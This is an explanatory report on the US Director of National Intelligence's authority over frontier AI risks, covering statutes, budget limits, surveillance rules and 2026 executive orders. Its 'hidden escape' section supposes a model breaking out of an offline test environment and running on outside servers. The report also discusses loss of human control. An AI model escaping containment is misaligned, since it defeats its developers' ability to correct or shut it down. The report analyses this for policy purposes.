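# The Director of National Intelligence and the oversight of frontier AI risks in the US government

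## What the office is and which AI risks concern it

The Director of National Intelligence (the Director) heads the US intelligence community, the 18 government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence, and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is the Director's staff. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and then served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, became the ninth Director on August 3, 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page.

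Two months later, on October 4, President Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). Its early work has concentrated on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). Congress, by contrast, designed the Director's own office to make spy agencies work together.

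### Why Congress created the post

The idea for the office predates the attacks that led to its creation. ODNI's *History* traces it to 1955, when a study for Congress recommended that the Director of Central Intelligence let a deputy run the CIA and concentrate on coordinating the whole intelligence effort. Studies returned to the idea over the next five decades.

The Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, managing the wider intelligence community and briefing the President as his chief analyst. The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded in 2004 that no recent director had done all three effectively, and that management of the community usually suffered. Even a director with enough time could not control the other agencies' money, hire or fire most of their senior managers, or set common standards for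 their staff and computer systems. The agencies that ran satellites and intercepted communications were part of the Defense Department, and their appropriations went to the Secretary of Defense. Each agency organized its work around its own method of collection, so none had all the information about a given threat.

By 2004, evidence was also mounting against the agencies' judgment, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Four former officials, including the first two Directors, John Negroponte and Michael McConnell, recount in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2024) how the errors over al-Qaeda and Iraq together made a large reform politically possible. The agencies had underestimated al-Qaeda, partly because they did not share what they knew, and had overestimated Iraq because analysts held too firmly to old assumptions. President Bush signed the Intelligence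 Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 2004, and ODNI opened in April 2005.

Congress enacted a weaker post than the 9/11 Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted a National Intelligence Director who would receive the money for national intelligence, divide it among the agencies and submit nominations for their heads to the President. Congress instead left nearly all the agencies under their departments, and section 1018 of the Act protects the department heads' statutory responsibilities. The Commission also wanted the new official inside the Executive Office of the President, but the section of the U.S. Code headed *Director of National Intelligence* provides that the Director "shall not be located within the Executive Office of the President." The same section bars the Director from also heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency. It does not explicitly bar the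 Director from leading a White House task force.

Negroponte, McConnell and their co-authors write that the Director was left with broad responsibilities but limited and often vague authorities. In their account, the Director is a "coordinator-in-chief", not a secretary of intelligence with a chain of command. The wording of section 1018 supports them on this point, although former holders of an office may be inclined to find its powers too small, and the journal's editor conceded that none of the issue's contributors were critics of the law. A second presidential commission, which examined the intelligence failure on Iraq, took a similar view in 2005. In the *Leadership and Management* chapter of its report, it described the intelligence community as "a loose confederation" and the new law as merely a framework.

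### The 18 agencies and the Director's three duties

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), two of the 18 organizations in the intelligence community are independent and the other 16 are part of six departments. ODNI counts itself as one of the 18.

| Where they sit | Members of the intelligence community |
|---|---|
| Independent | ODNI; Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) |
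| Defense Department | National Security Agency (NSA); Defense Intelligence Agency; National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; National Reconnaissance Office; the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force |
| Justice | The intelligence arms of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Homeland Security | Office of Intelligence and Analysis; Coast Guard Intelligence |
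| State | Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| Energy | Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence |
| Treasury | Office of Intelligence and Analysis |

Half of the intelligence community belongs to the Defense Department. A September 2025 executive order gave the department the "secondary title" Department of War, so official documents now often refer to a Secretary of War. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee before his confirmation, Clayton said that the Director and the Secretary share responsibility for the department's intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence reports to the Secretary in that role, and to the Director when acting as Director of Defense Intelligence.

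In the same questionnaire, the committee named the Director's three core responsibilities: advising the President on intelligence, leading the intelligence community, and overseeing and directing the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves national policymakers. The statute lists the same three responsibilities and makes them all subject to the President's "authority, direction, and control."

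The Director advises the President mainly by bringing him what the agencies have found. Under the statute, this intelligence should be timely, objective and independent of political considerations. The Director usually presents it at the President's Daily Brief, where being present matters as much as what the briefing contains. When McConnell suggested that he did not need to attend every in-person briefing, Bush told him that he did, because other officials would notice who was first into the Oval Office and last out, and would respond to him accordingly. Bush called this "informal authority". It is not one of the Director's formal powers, and it lasts only as long as the President wants it to.

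The Director leads the intelligence community largely by setting priorities. A deputy at ODNI manages the process that ranks the subjects the agencies should collect and report on. If the Director moved the work of a foreign AI laboratory up that ranking, the CIA and the NSA would have reason to put more effort into collecting intelligence on it, though their own heads would still run the operations.

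Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025 (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025). The request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026). The Pentagon requested $50.0 billion for military intelligence, which has a separate budget (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). The Director's program is thus about 62 percent of the combined request. Apart from unclassified items, ODNI publishes only the program's total, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it pays for work on AI.

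### Five kinds of AI risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, even if it has not changed. "Covered frontier model" is a narrower, official label that Trump created in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, for models that pass a classified threshold of skill in cyber operations.

The risks of frontier models fall roughly into five kinds, and they lie at very different distances from the Director's work.

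The AI risk closest to the Director's existing work is the development of AI by foreign rivals. Another government may build models that improve its weapons, hacking or surveillance, and it will probably not announce its progress. Finding out is ordinary intelligence work, and all three of the Director's duties apply to it directly.

Rivals may also steal American models. A frontier model's weights are a file of numbers produced through expensive training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for that training. A thief might hack the company or recruit an employee. Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper and produces an imitation without a break-in. ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center, whose head advises the Director, sets national priorities for counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign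 spies. The FBI, which is both a law enforcement and an intelligence agency, investigates. ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies coordinates support for the government's work on investment security, which matters because a foreign buyer can sometimes acquire technology by investing in the company that owns it.

A third danger is misuse, in which someone uses a model to break into computer systems or to help make a biological weapon. How far this concerns the Director depends on who the user is. Intelligence agencies have long targeted foreign governments and terrorist groups, while an American criminal acting alone is mainly a matter for the police. Current policy also treats the two forms of misuse differently. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a cybersecurity measure on its face,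 and the threshold for a covered frontier model is based on tests of cyber capability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify on that basis.

AI that the government uses can fail too. An analyst may pass on a summary in which a model has invented a fact, or a military system may misidentify a target. The Director is responsible here as a manager, because the intelligence agencies are among the users. Allison Curran, one of the Director's deputies, is also the intelligence community's chief AI officer and chairs a council of chief AI officers. In the Iraq episode, analysts overlooked or played down evidence that did not fit their assumptions. A model that repeated analysts' assumptions in fluent prose could make the same mistake harder to spot.

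Loss of human control is the risk furthest from the office's work. It occurs when a model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. This could happen in an American company's data center without any foreign involvement. The intelligence agencies might well detect such an event abroad, but it is much less clear what they would contribute at home. When the Senate committee asked Clayton how the agencies should help to protect commercial computer networks, he offered to share information about foreign threats and noted that their foreign focus is "just part" of the national effort. The same limit would apply even more strongly to an accident inside an American laboratory.

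These kinds of risk overlap. A foreign army can use a stolen model, and a criminal can misuse a model that its developer no longer controls. Distinguishing them is still useful because the evidence about each comes from different sources, and different officials can act on it.

### Other federal bodies

Five other bodies come up repeatedly in federal AI policy:

- The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems. It belongs to the Defense Department as well as to the intelligence community.
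- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models and works with the companies that make them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water.
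- The National Cyber Director advises the President on cybersecurity policy and coordinates it from within the White House.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the "White House science office", advises the President on science and technology, including AI.

Most of them have tasks under Executive Order 14409. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director among those who were to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. In its passage on testing models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns roles to the heads of the NSA, CISA and NIST, the National Cyber Director and the President's assistant for science and technology. That list does not include the Director of National Intelligence, but a reference to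 "other agencies, as appropriate" leaves room for ODNI to take part.

### Four meanings of "oversee"

People who write that the Director "oversees" AI can mean any of four activities, and much of the confusion about the office comes from switching between them without saying so.

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence community by setting its agencies' priorities, directing their budgets and checking that they obey the law. The Senate and House intelligence committees oversee the Director in the same way.

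Assessing a danger means judging from evidence how likely it is and how bad it would be. Analysts across the intelligence community could assess the danger from a Chinese AI model or from a plot to steal an American one. Their assessment changes nothing by itself, and even a sound one may be very unwelcome to the officials who receive it.

Advising a president means giving the president such a judgment, and perhaps a recommendation. The president then decides, and nobody is bound by the advice. But a trusted adviser can still have more effect on policy than an official who has formal powers but no access to the president, which was Bush's point to McConnell.

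None of the Director's three duties includes regulating companies, which means imposing legally enforceable requirements on private firms, such as a license they must hold before releasing a product. The testing of models under Executive Order 14409 isn't regulation either, since the order's section on testing expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). While Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, which led to over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. The Director's office gives him no comparable power over AI companies. Another member of his task force, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

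## What the law lets the Director do

Most of the Director's powers come from the National Security Act of 1947, as Congress amended it in 2004, and from the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981). The Act's main list of powers is in section 3024 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The order contains the standing presidential rules for the intelligence agencies. Ronald Reagan signed it, and George W. Bush revised it in 2008 to fit the new office of Director. A president can rewrite the order, but not the Act, without Congress.

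Congress last amended the law on the Director's powers in December 2025. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, it repealed two of those powers, one over staff transfers and one over new centers, and moved most subsections up by one letter. The power to set priorities, which older commentary cites as section 3024(f), is now section 3024(e).

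### Priorities and access to information

The Director's strongest power over the agencies is to "manage and direct the tasking" of their work. Under the Act, the Director approves requirements for what they should collect and analyze, and resolves the conflict when two of them want the same satellite for different purposes. The executive order also lets the Director assign analysis to any agency that produces it, after consulting the agency's head. For example, the Director could order an assessment of how quickly Chinese laboratories could copy an American model.

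The President can override these instructions, and the Secretary of Defense can direct some collection under plans agreed with the Director. Outside the intelligence community, the Director can issue only "advisory tasking", a request that other departments answer under their own policies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is outside the intelligence community, so the Director could ask its staff to examine a model but could not require them to.

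The Director sets priorities for intelligence gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on electronic surveillance and searches for intelligence purposes. But the Director may not direct or carry out a wiretap or search under that law unless another statute or an executive order authorizes it.

The Director has broader authority to see information than to give instructions. Under Executive Order 12333, the heads of all departments must give the Director access to information relevant to national security, except what the law, the President or the Attorney General excludes. The Director could therefore see the results of a government test of a frontier model even if ODNI had no part in the test. This right covers only information that the government has. ODNI can also collect information itself, openly or from public sources, so its staff can read what an AI company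 publishes and ask the company's executives questions, which they can decline to answer.

The Director can also share intelligence. The Act's list of recipients ends with "such other persons" as the Director thinks appropriate, which is broad enough to include an AI company that needs to know who is trying to steal from it.

### The budget

Each year the Director gives the agencies guidance, collects their proposals, decides on a single budget for the National Intelligence Program and presents it to the President. Once Congress has appropriated the money, the White House budget office releases it at the Director's "exclusive direction". If a department's comptroller handles the money in a way that conflicts with that direction, the Director must report it to the President and Congress within 15 days. The money still passes through the departments, and the Director only helps the Secretary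 of Defense draw up the budget for military intelligence.

The Director has much less freedom to move money during the year. A transfer needs the budget office's approval and must go to a higher-priority activity. Unless the department head agrees to more, the total taken from any department or agency in a year must be below $150 million and below 5 percent of its money in the program. The dollar limit is the lower one for any department with more than $3 billion in the program, and it equals only about 0.2 percent of the program's total budget. A Director who discovered in March that the agencies badly lacked AI specialists could probably start a small program that year, but a large one would need other officials' consent or have to wait for the next budget.

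The Director's own office has far less to spend. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) authorizes about $679 million for the Director's management account, plus a classified amount.

Until that law passed, the Director could also, with the budget office's approval, transfer up to 100 people to a new intelligence center in its first year and move others between agencies for up to two years. Congress repealed this power and the Director's statutory authority to create new centers. The 2008 text of the executive order still allows the Director to establish them. A new center for AI would therefore rest on the order alone, and it is unclear how much authority a president can restore by order after Congress has removed it from the statute.

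### Security standards

The Director sets uniform security standards for intelligence information, common technical standards for the agencies' computer systems, and the rules on who may see the most sensitive secrets. The Director also approves purchases related to the agencies' shared information technology. An agency that wants to run a frontier model on a classified network is subject to these powers. In his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Clayton described them as strong, which seems right for the agencies' own networks.

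The Director's powers over the security of classified information come closest to binding AI companies. A contractor with access to classified information must have a security plan that meets the Director's standards, and its contract must require it to follow the plan. The Director must periodically assess these plans. The agencies' rules for catching disloyal or careless insiders also apply at contractors' facilities with access to a classified network. An AI company that sells to the CIA therefore accepts some government supervision that its competitors may not have.

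A company accepts these terms by signing a contract, and one that does no classified work has no obligations to the Director under this provision. The standards are also meant for intelligence networks, so they're a poor fit for the separate commercial systems on which a company trains and tests its next model. If a contractor breaks the terms, the agency's natural remedy is to end the contract. NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, also addresses ending contracts.

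### Appointments

Department heads need the Director's agreement to fill eight senior intelligence posts or to recommend candidates for them to the President. The eight include the directors of the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the FBI official in charge of its national security branch. For other posts, such as the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the department head only has to consult the Director. If the two cannot agree on one of the eight, both can take the matter to the President. The order does not change the President's own power to appoint and dismiss officials.

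The Director has less say over dismissals. The Director can recommend that the President remove the head of the CIA. For the head of the NSA, the Director and the Secretary of Defense consult each other, and if they disagree, either can recommend removal.

The Director of National Intelligence can block the Secretary's candidate for NSA director. This matters for AI mainly because the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The Director of National Intelligence does not make that decision, and the order gives the Director no comparable say over who runs NIST or CISA.

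### Compliance with the law and shared control of the NSA

The Act requires the Director to ensure that the CIA obeys the Constitution and the law. For the other agencies, the Director must do this "through the host executive departments". If the Director suspected that the CIA was using an AI system to search Americans' data unlawfully, he could raise it with the CIA directly. If he suspected the same of the NSA, he would have to work through the Defense Department.

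The Director could also open an accountability review, an inquiry into a failure by an agency or its staff. Such a review can lead to a recommendation to dismiss people. The agency's head can reject the recommendation but must then explain why to the intelligence committees. ODNI also has a civil liberties office, but according to ODNI's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page, it handles complaints about abuses in ODNI's own programs and operations, so it would not be the place to send a complaint about an AI company.

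The NSA is an example of how complicated shared control can become. The Secretary of Defense runs signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, for the whole government "in coordination with the Director". The NSA's director also manages the security of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command and other classified work. In that role, the NSA's director is responsible to both the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The same military officer leads U.S. Cyber Command, which is outside the intelligence community. Clayton told the Senate committee that he supports having one officer lead both.

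Suppose the Director wants the NSA's best AI specialists to look for stolen model weights, and the Secretary of Defense wants them for a military operation. Executive Order 12333 requires the agencies to carry out the Director's directives. But a department head who thinks a directive interferes with his statutory responsibilities can take the dispute to the Director, the National Security Council or the President. The order does not make clear whether the NSA, which answers to both officials, must comply in the meantime, so its director would have good reason to want them to settle the dispute themselves.

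### Limits inside the United States

The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations and persons, or international terrorists. Counterintelligence covers both spying and sabotage on their behalf. "National intelligence" is broader and can include information gathered inside the United States on "any other matter bearing on" national or homeland security, provided that the information concerns more than one agency. Analysts can therefore write about a danger from an American AI model once they have the facts, but collecting those facts is much harder.

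A company incorporated in the United States is a "United States person" under the order unless a foreign government directs and controls it. An American AI company thus has much the same protection as a citizen. The agencies may collect, keep or share information about it only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Those procedures cover public information, information collected with the company's consent, foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and information needed to protect people's safety, among other categories.

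No agency except the FBI may collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. The CIA generally may not conduct electronic surveillance in the country. Before an agency uses a technique for which the police would need a warrant, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An intelligence agency would also struggle to place someone secretly on a company's staff, because people acting for the agencies must normally disclose that connection to any American organization they join. Exceptions require approved procedures and an essential purpose.

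These rules come mostly from the executive order, so a president could loosen some of them within the limits set by the Constitution and the surveillance laws. Congress has been moving toward tighter limits in at least one area. A bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section limiting domestic activities at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI.

### No power over private companies

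Sections 3023 and 3024 do not let the Director license, inspect, fine or give orders to a private company. The words "license", "fine" and "subpoena" do not appear in them, and "inspect" appears only within the title "inspector general". The Director can issue regulations, but these cover matters such as outside jobs for intelligence employees and fundraising for their families.

A few provisions involve companies. The Director can set security terms for contractors and approve research and prototype agreements of up to $75 million. He can also analyze the risks of some foreign investments and must send that analysis to the intelligence committees, but this does not let him block a deal. These provisions let him buy, warn or advise. Executive Order 12333 adds nothing to these powers because, by its own terms, it is "intended only to improve the internal management of the executive branch".

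Under section 3024, the Director performs "such other intelligence-related functions as the President may direct". Deciding whether an American company may release a product would be hard to describe as an intelligence function, and a president cannot use the clause to pass on a power over companies that he does not have himself. Before 2022 the clause read "such other functions", and a lawyer could have argued that it covered almost anything. Congress then inserted "intelligence-related", and in 2024 it required the Director to notify the intelligence committees of any direction the President gives under the clause.

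The AI part of the latest intelligence act, which Congress passed in December 2025, does not appear to supply what these sections lack, though other statutes might. Its four sections cover AI security guidance, the agencies' development and use of AI, public models on classified systems, and a ban on using the Chinese AI service DeepSeek on the agencies' systems.

### A worked case: the hidden escape

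In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an unreleased model. The model gets out of its test environment, which should have had no internet connection, and runs on outside servers for two days before engineers shut it down. The executives tell nobody. The company also sells a different model to the CIA.

The case has two versions, one with no foreign government involved and one in which a foreign intelligence service bribed an engineer to let the model out and kept a copy.

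| Director's power | No foreign government involved | Foreign service has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Can request analysis of what agencies already lawfully hold; cannot send the CIA or NSA after the company | Can make the foreign service, and its use of the model, a top target |
| Access to information | Covers anything another federal agency knows, which may be nothing | Also covers what the CIA, NSA and FBI learn about the operation |
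| Budget | Can fund better ways to detect escaped models, too late for this one | Can also shift limited sums to the agencies on the case |
| Security standards | Cover the company's classified work for the CIA, probably not its commercial test environment | Same, but the bribery is a strong reason to reassess the company's security plan |
| Appointments | No use | No use |
| Legal compliance | Can review an agency that knew and did nothing; cannot review the company | Can also review an agency that missed the foreign operation |
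| Orders to the company | None | None |

The main obstacle in the domestic version is that the Director's useful powers work on information the government already has, and the executives have kept the escape from the government. An agency might still discover it by accident, for example if an NSA analyst watching a foreign hacker noticed odd traffic from the model on the same server. The agency could keep incidentally obtained information that might indicate a crime, and its head would have to report certain suspected crimes to the Attorney General. The FBI could then investigate, with technical help from the NSA if the NSA's general counsel approved. The FBI might not find much to charge. The model may have broken into someone's computers, but keeping quiet about an accident is illegal only if some law requires the company to report it.

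The order's definitions also fit this version badly. An American-made model acting on nobody's behalf is not a foreign government, organization or person, or a terrorist, even when it runs on a server in another country. Agencies could probably collect information about the server's foreign owner. Their lawyers might also argue that information about the model fits the category for information needed to protect people's safety. But the definitions date from 1981 and 2008, when drafters had little reason to plan for a threat with no person or government behind it.

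Because of the bribe, the CIA and the NSA could pursue the foreign service abroad, while the FBI coordinated counterintelligence work at home. The engineer might count as an agent of a foreign power, in which case the government could surveil the engineer with the approvals that the law requires. The Director, who oversees relations with allied intelligence services, could arrange for their help. The agencies might lack one important tool, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. It had lapsed when Clayton answered the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2026.

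The company would still be a US person, because bribing one engineer does not amount to directing and controlling the corporation. If the foreign government did direct and control the company, the company would lose that status, and the agencies could investigate it far more freely. Even then, the Director could not order the company to disclose the escape or delete the model.

### Does the Director "oversee" frontier AI?

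The case for saying so can be set out in four steps:

1. The Director oversees the intelligence community.
2. The intelligence community is responsible for threats to national security.
3. Frontier AI is a threat to national security.
4. Therefore the Director oversees frontier AI.

The Director oversees the intelligence community, but shares control of 16 of its 18 members with the heads of their departments. It is reasonable to treat at least some frontier models as a threat to national security, and the order's definition of national intelligence is broad enough to include them. The claim that the intelligence community is "responsible for" such threats is less precise, because its main job is to find out about them and inform the people who decide what to do. The CIA's covert operations and the FBI's counterintelligence work go beyond gathering and sharing information, but neither amounts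 to a general duty to prevent every danger.

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were entirely true. The Director's oversight of the analysts who study the Russian navy, for example, does not give him oversight of that navy.

If "oversee" means to assess a danger and advise the President about it, the conclusion holds for foreign AI, but for American AI it holds only as far as the government can lawfully get the facts. If "oversee" means to supervise government agencies, the conclusion holds for the AI that intelligence agencies use, though the departments share control. If "oversee" means to regulate companies, the argument must also show that some law gives the Director authority over them. Neither the National Security Act's sections on the Director nor Executive Order 12333 gives that authority.

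## Watching foreign AI and protecting American AI companies from spies

The Director's role in AI policy is clearest when a foreign government or company is involved. The Director's office helps find out what foreign developers can do, the kind of work intelligence agencies have long done on other subjects. It also helps American companies protect their models from spies, though this works only if the companies agree to it.

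### From a question to an assessment

Suppose the President asks whether Chinese laboratories could keep pace with American ones if they lost all access to American models. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a Director should make sure intelligence priorities "reflect the Administration's national security priorities" and should look for critical gaps in what the agencies know. A question from the President would therefore rank high, though it would still compete with questions about Iranian missiles for linguists and case officers. To answer it, the NSA might look for messages in which Chinese engineers discuss where their training data came from, and the CIA might try to recruit one of the engineers.

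Some of the answer would be in public documents. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained AI systems for defense on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 documents, including company disclosures and job advertisements. Such documents can show that a researcher used an American model, but they rarely show how much worse the Chinese system would have been without it. The agencies would probably need secret sources to learn that.

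Analysts at several agencies would then write up their judgments, and they may well disagree. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that coordinates assessments for the whole intelligence community, would try to combine their work into a single assessment. Most of these assessments stay secret. The best-known exception is the Annual Threat Assessment, which ODNI publishes in response to a provision of the intelligence act for fiscal 2021.

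Trump later ordered the Director, in section 4(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI that threatens US national security, economic security or strategic competitiveness. The order covers every stage of production, from chips and data labeling to finished applications, as well as what foreigners use AI for. It also covers foreign "AI governance and policies", which would plainly include a Chinese rule that gave the army access to private companies' models. It would arguably also include an ally's regulation that made business harder for American AI companies, since a threat to competitiveness is enough.

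The Director already had the power to set this priority, and section 4(e) directs his use of that power without expanding it. Unlike most of the provisions around it, the section has no deadline, and Trump did not name any subjects that should get less attention in exchange. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how far the Director has carried out the section.

### AI in the annual threat assessments

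Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, presented ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, eleven weeks before Trump signed NSPM-11. In a section of little more than a page, ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. ODNI notes that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and judges that AI could also help with weapons design and with cyber attack and defense. Much of the rest of the section is about advanced chips, which only a few regions can make.

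At the hearing, Gabbard gave an example of misuse. In August 2025, the perpetrators of a data-extortion operation had used an AI tool against government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The same article compares the last three assessments:

| Year | Main points about AI |
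|---|---|
| 2024 | AI is "moving into its industrial age"; it could help to develop new chemical weapons and materials; authoritarian governments may use it for fake content, surveillance and repression abroad |
| 2025 | China has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030; Russia uses AI on the battlefield, especially against drones; Russian deepfakes get a brief mention |
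| 2026 | AI is already changing warfare; China is adopting it at scale; chips are a strategic priority; humans must keep control; there is no meaningful discussion of disinformation or election interference |

The assessment gives AI much more prominence than before but no longer covers disinformation. Defense One connects the omission to the administration's wider dismantling of government work against misinformation. In her opening statement, Gabbard (2026) told the senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. Both explanations can be true, because the administration wrote that strategy. Neither is evidence that foreign governments have stopped using AI for propaganda. The day before Gabbard spoke, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

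The AI section also leaves out distillation and the theft of model weights. OpenAI had sent a memo about distillation to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February, as Mahmood noted in written testimony to that committee in April. The agencies may have covered the subject in classified work, but a member of Congress who relied on the public text in March would not have learned of the threat that within weeks became the center of the government's AI security policy.

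The assessment covers loss of control only briefly. ODNI calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and adds that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to limit the risks of autonomy. This is more advice than intelligence, because the analysts don't estimate how likely loss of control is, whereas on Taiwan, for example, they write what Beijing will "probably" or "almost certainly" do. They also don't indicate whether they mean Chinese or American models.

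Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees the document as a structural shift toward treating technological rivalry as geopolitical competition. That fairly describes its emphasis, but the public version contains few facts about foreign AI.

### What the Section 702 lapse changed

Agencies need a way to collect information on their high priorities. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Section 702, which covers foreigners' messages held by American companies, is "our most critical foreign intelligence authority". *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites ODNI's estimate that the agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and the government's statement that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it.

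Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Democrats had opposed an extension after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead ODNI, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

Collection continued anyway. Section 702 relies on certifications that a special court approves for a year at a time, and the law lets each one run its full term. The court approved the latest in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027, and that companies must comply until then. In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, the agencies could therefore still use Section 702 against the foreign service that kept a copy.

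So far, the lapse has limited the agencies less than Clayton's description might suggest. How much Section 702 helps with foreign AI in particular is less clear. Each certification sets the scope of a year's collection, but the government has not published the court's order, so outsiders cannot tell how well that scope fits Chinese AI companies. The authority also depends on people using American services. The agencies can get a Chinese engineer's messages if he uses an American email account to arrange access to an American model through a reseller, but they need another method if his colleagues discuss the plan on a Chinese app.

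In November, the Director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress in a letter to restore and extend the authority. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach an extension to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that waiting until next year would produce "a very different 702". In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense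 bill would include an extension.

Wyden and civil liberties groups want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collected messages for Americans' communications. If the FBI suspects that an American engineer at an AI company is selling a model to a foreign service, its agents can now search the data for the engineer's name with approval from inside the FBI. A warrant rule would protect innocent employees who have friends or relatives abroad, but it might delay the discovery of a thief. By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

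### Help for willing companies

Intelligence that a foreign service wants a model helps protect it only if someone tells the company. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy, the Director and the head of the NSA 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The NSA carries out its part through its AI Security Center.

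In the simplest form of partnership, the agencies may share threat intelligence with a company, telling it which foreign group is targeting its models and how that group usually gets in. Government and company specialists may also hold joint red-team exercises, attacking the company's systems as a spy would to find weak points before spies do. The partnerships may also include better physical and digital security for data centers, research that companies cannot do alone, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

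The agencies may also help companies to vet their staff. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The FBI may know things that a résumé and references don't show, such as that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. But an applicant could lose a job because of secret information that he cannot rebut, and people with family in China would probably be affected most. The published memorandum has no safeguard against this, although it does require the agencies' own use of AI to respect civil liberties.

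The text of section 4(c) is weaker than the directive described in Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), which says the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centers. Companies can decline, and the agencies can leave out any item on the list. Agencies have to coordinate their approaches to industry only "when practicable", so a company could have to deal with four government partners that have not consulted one another. Section 4(c) also sets no minimum level of security for a frontier model.

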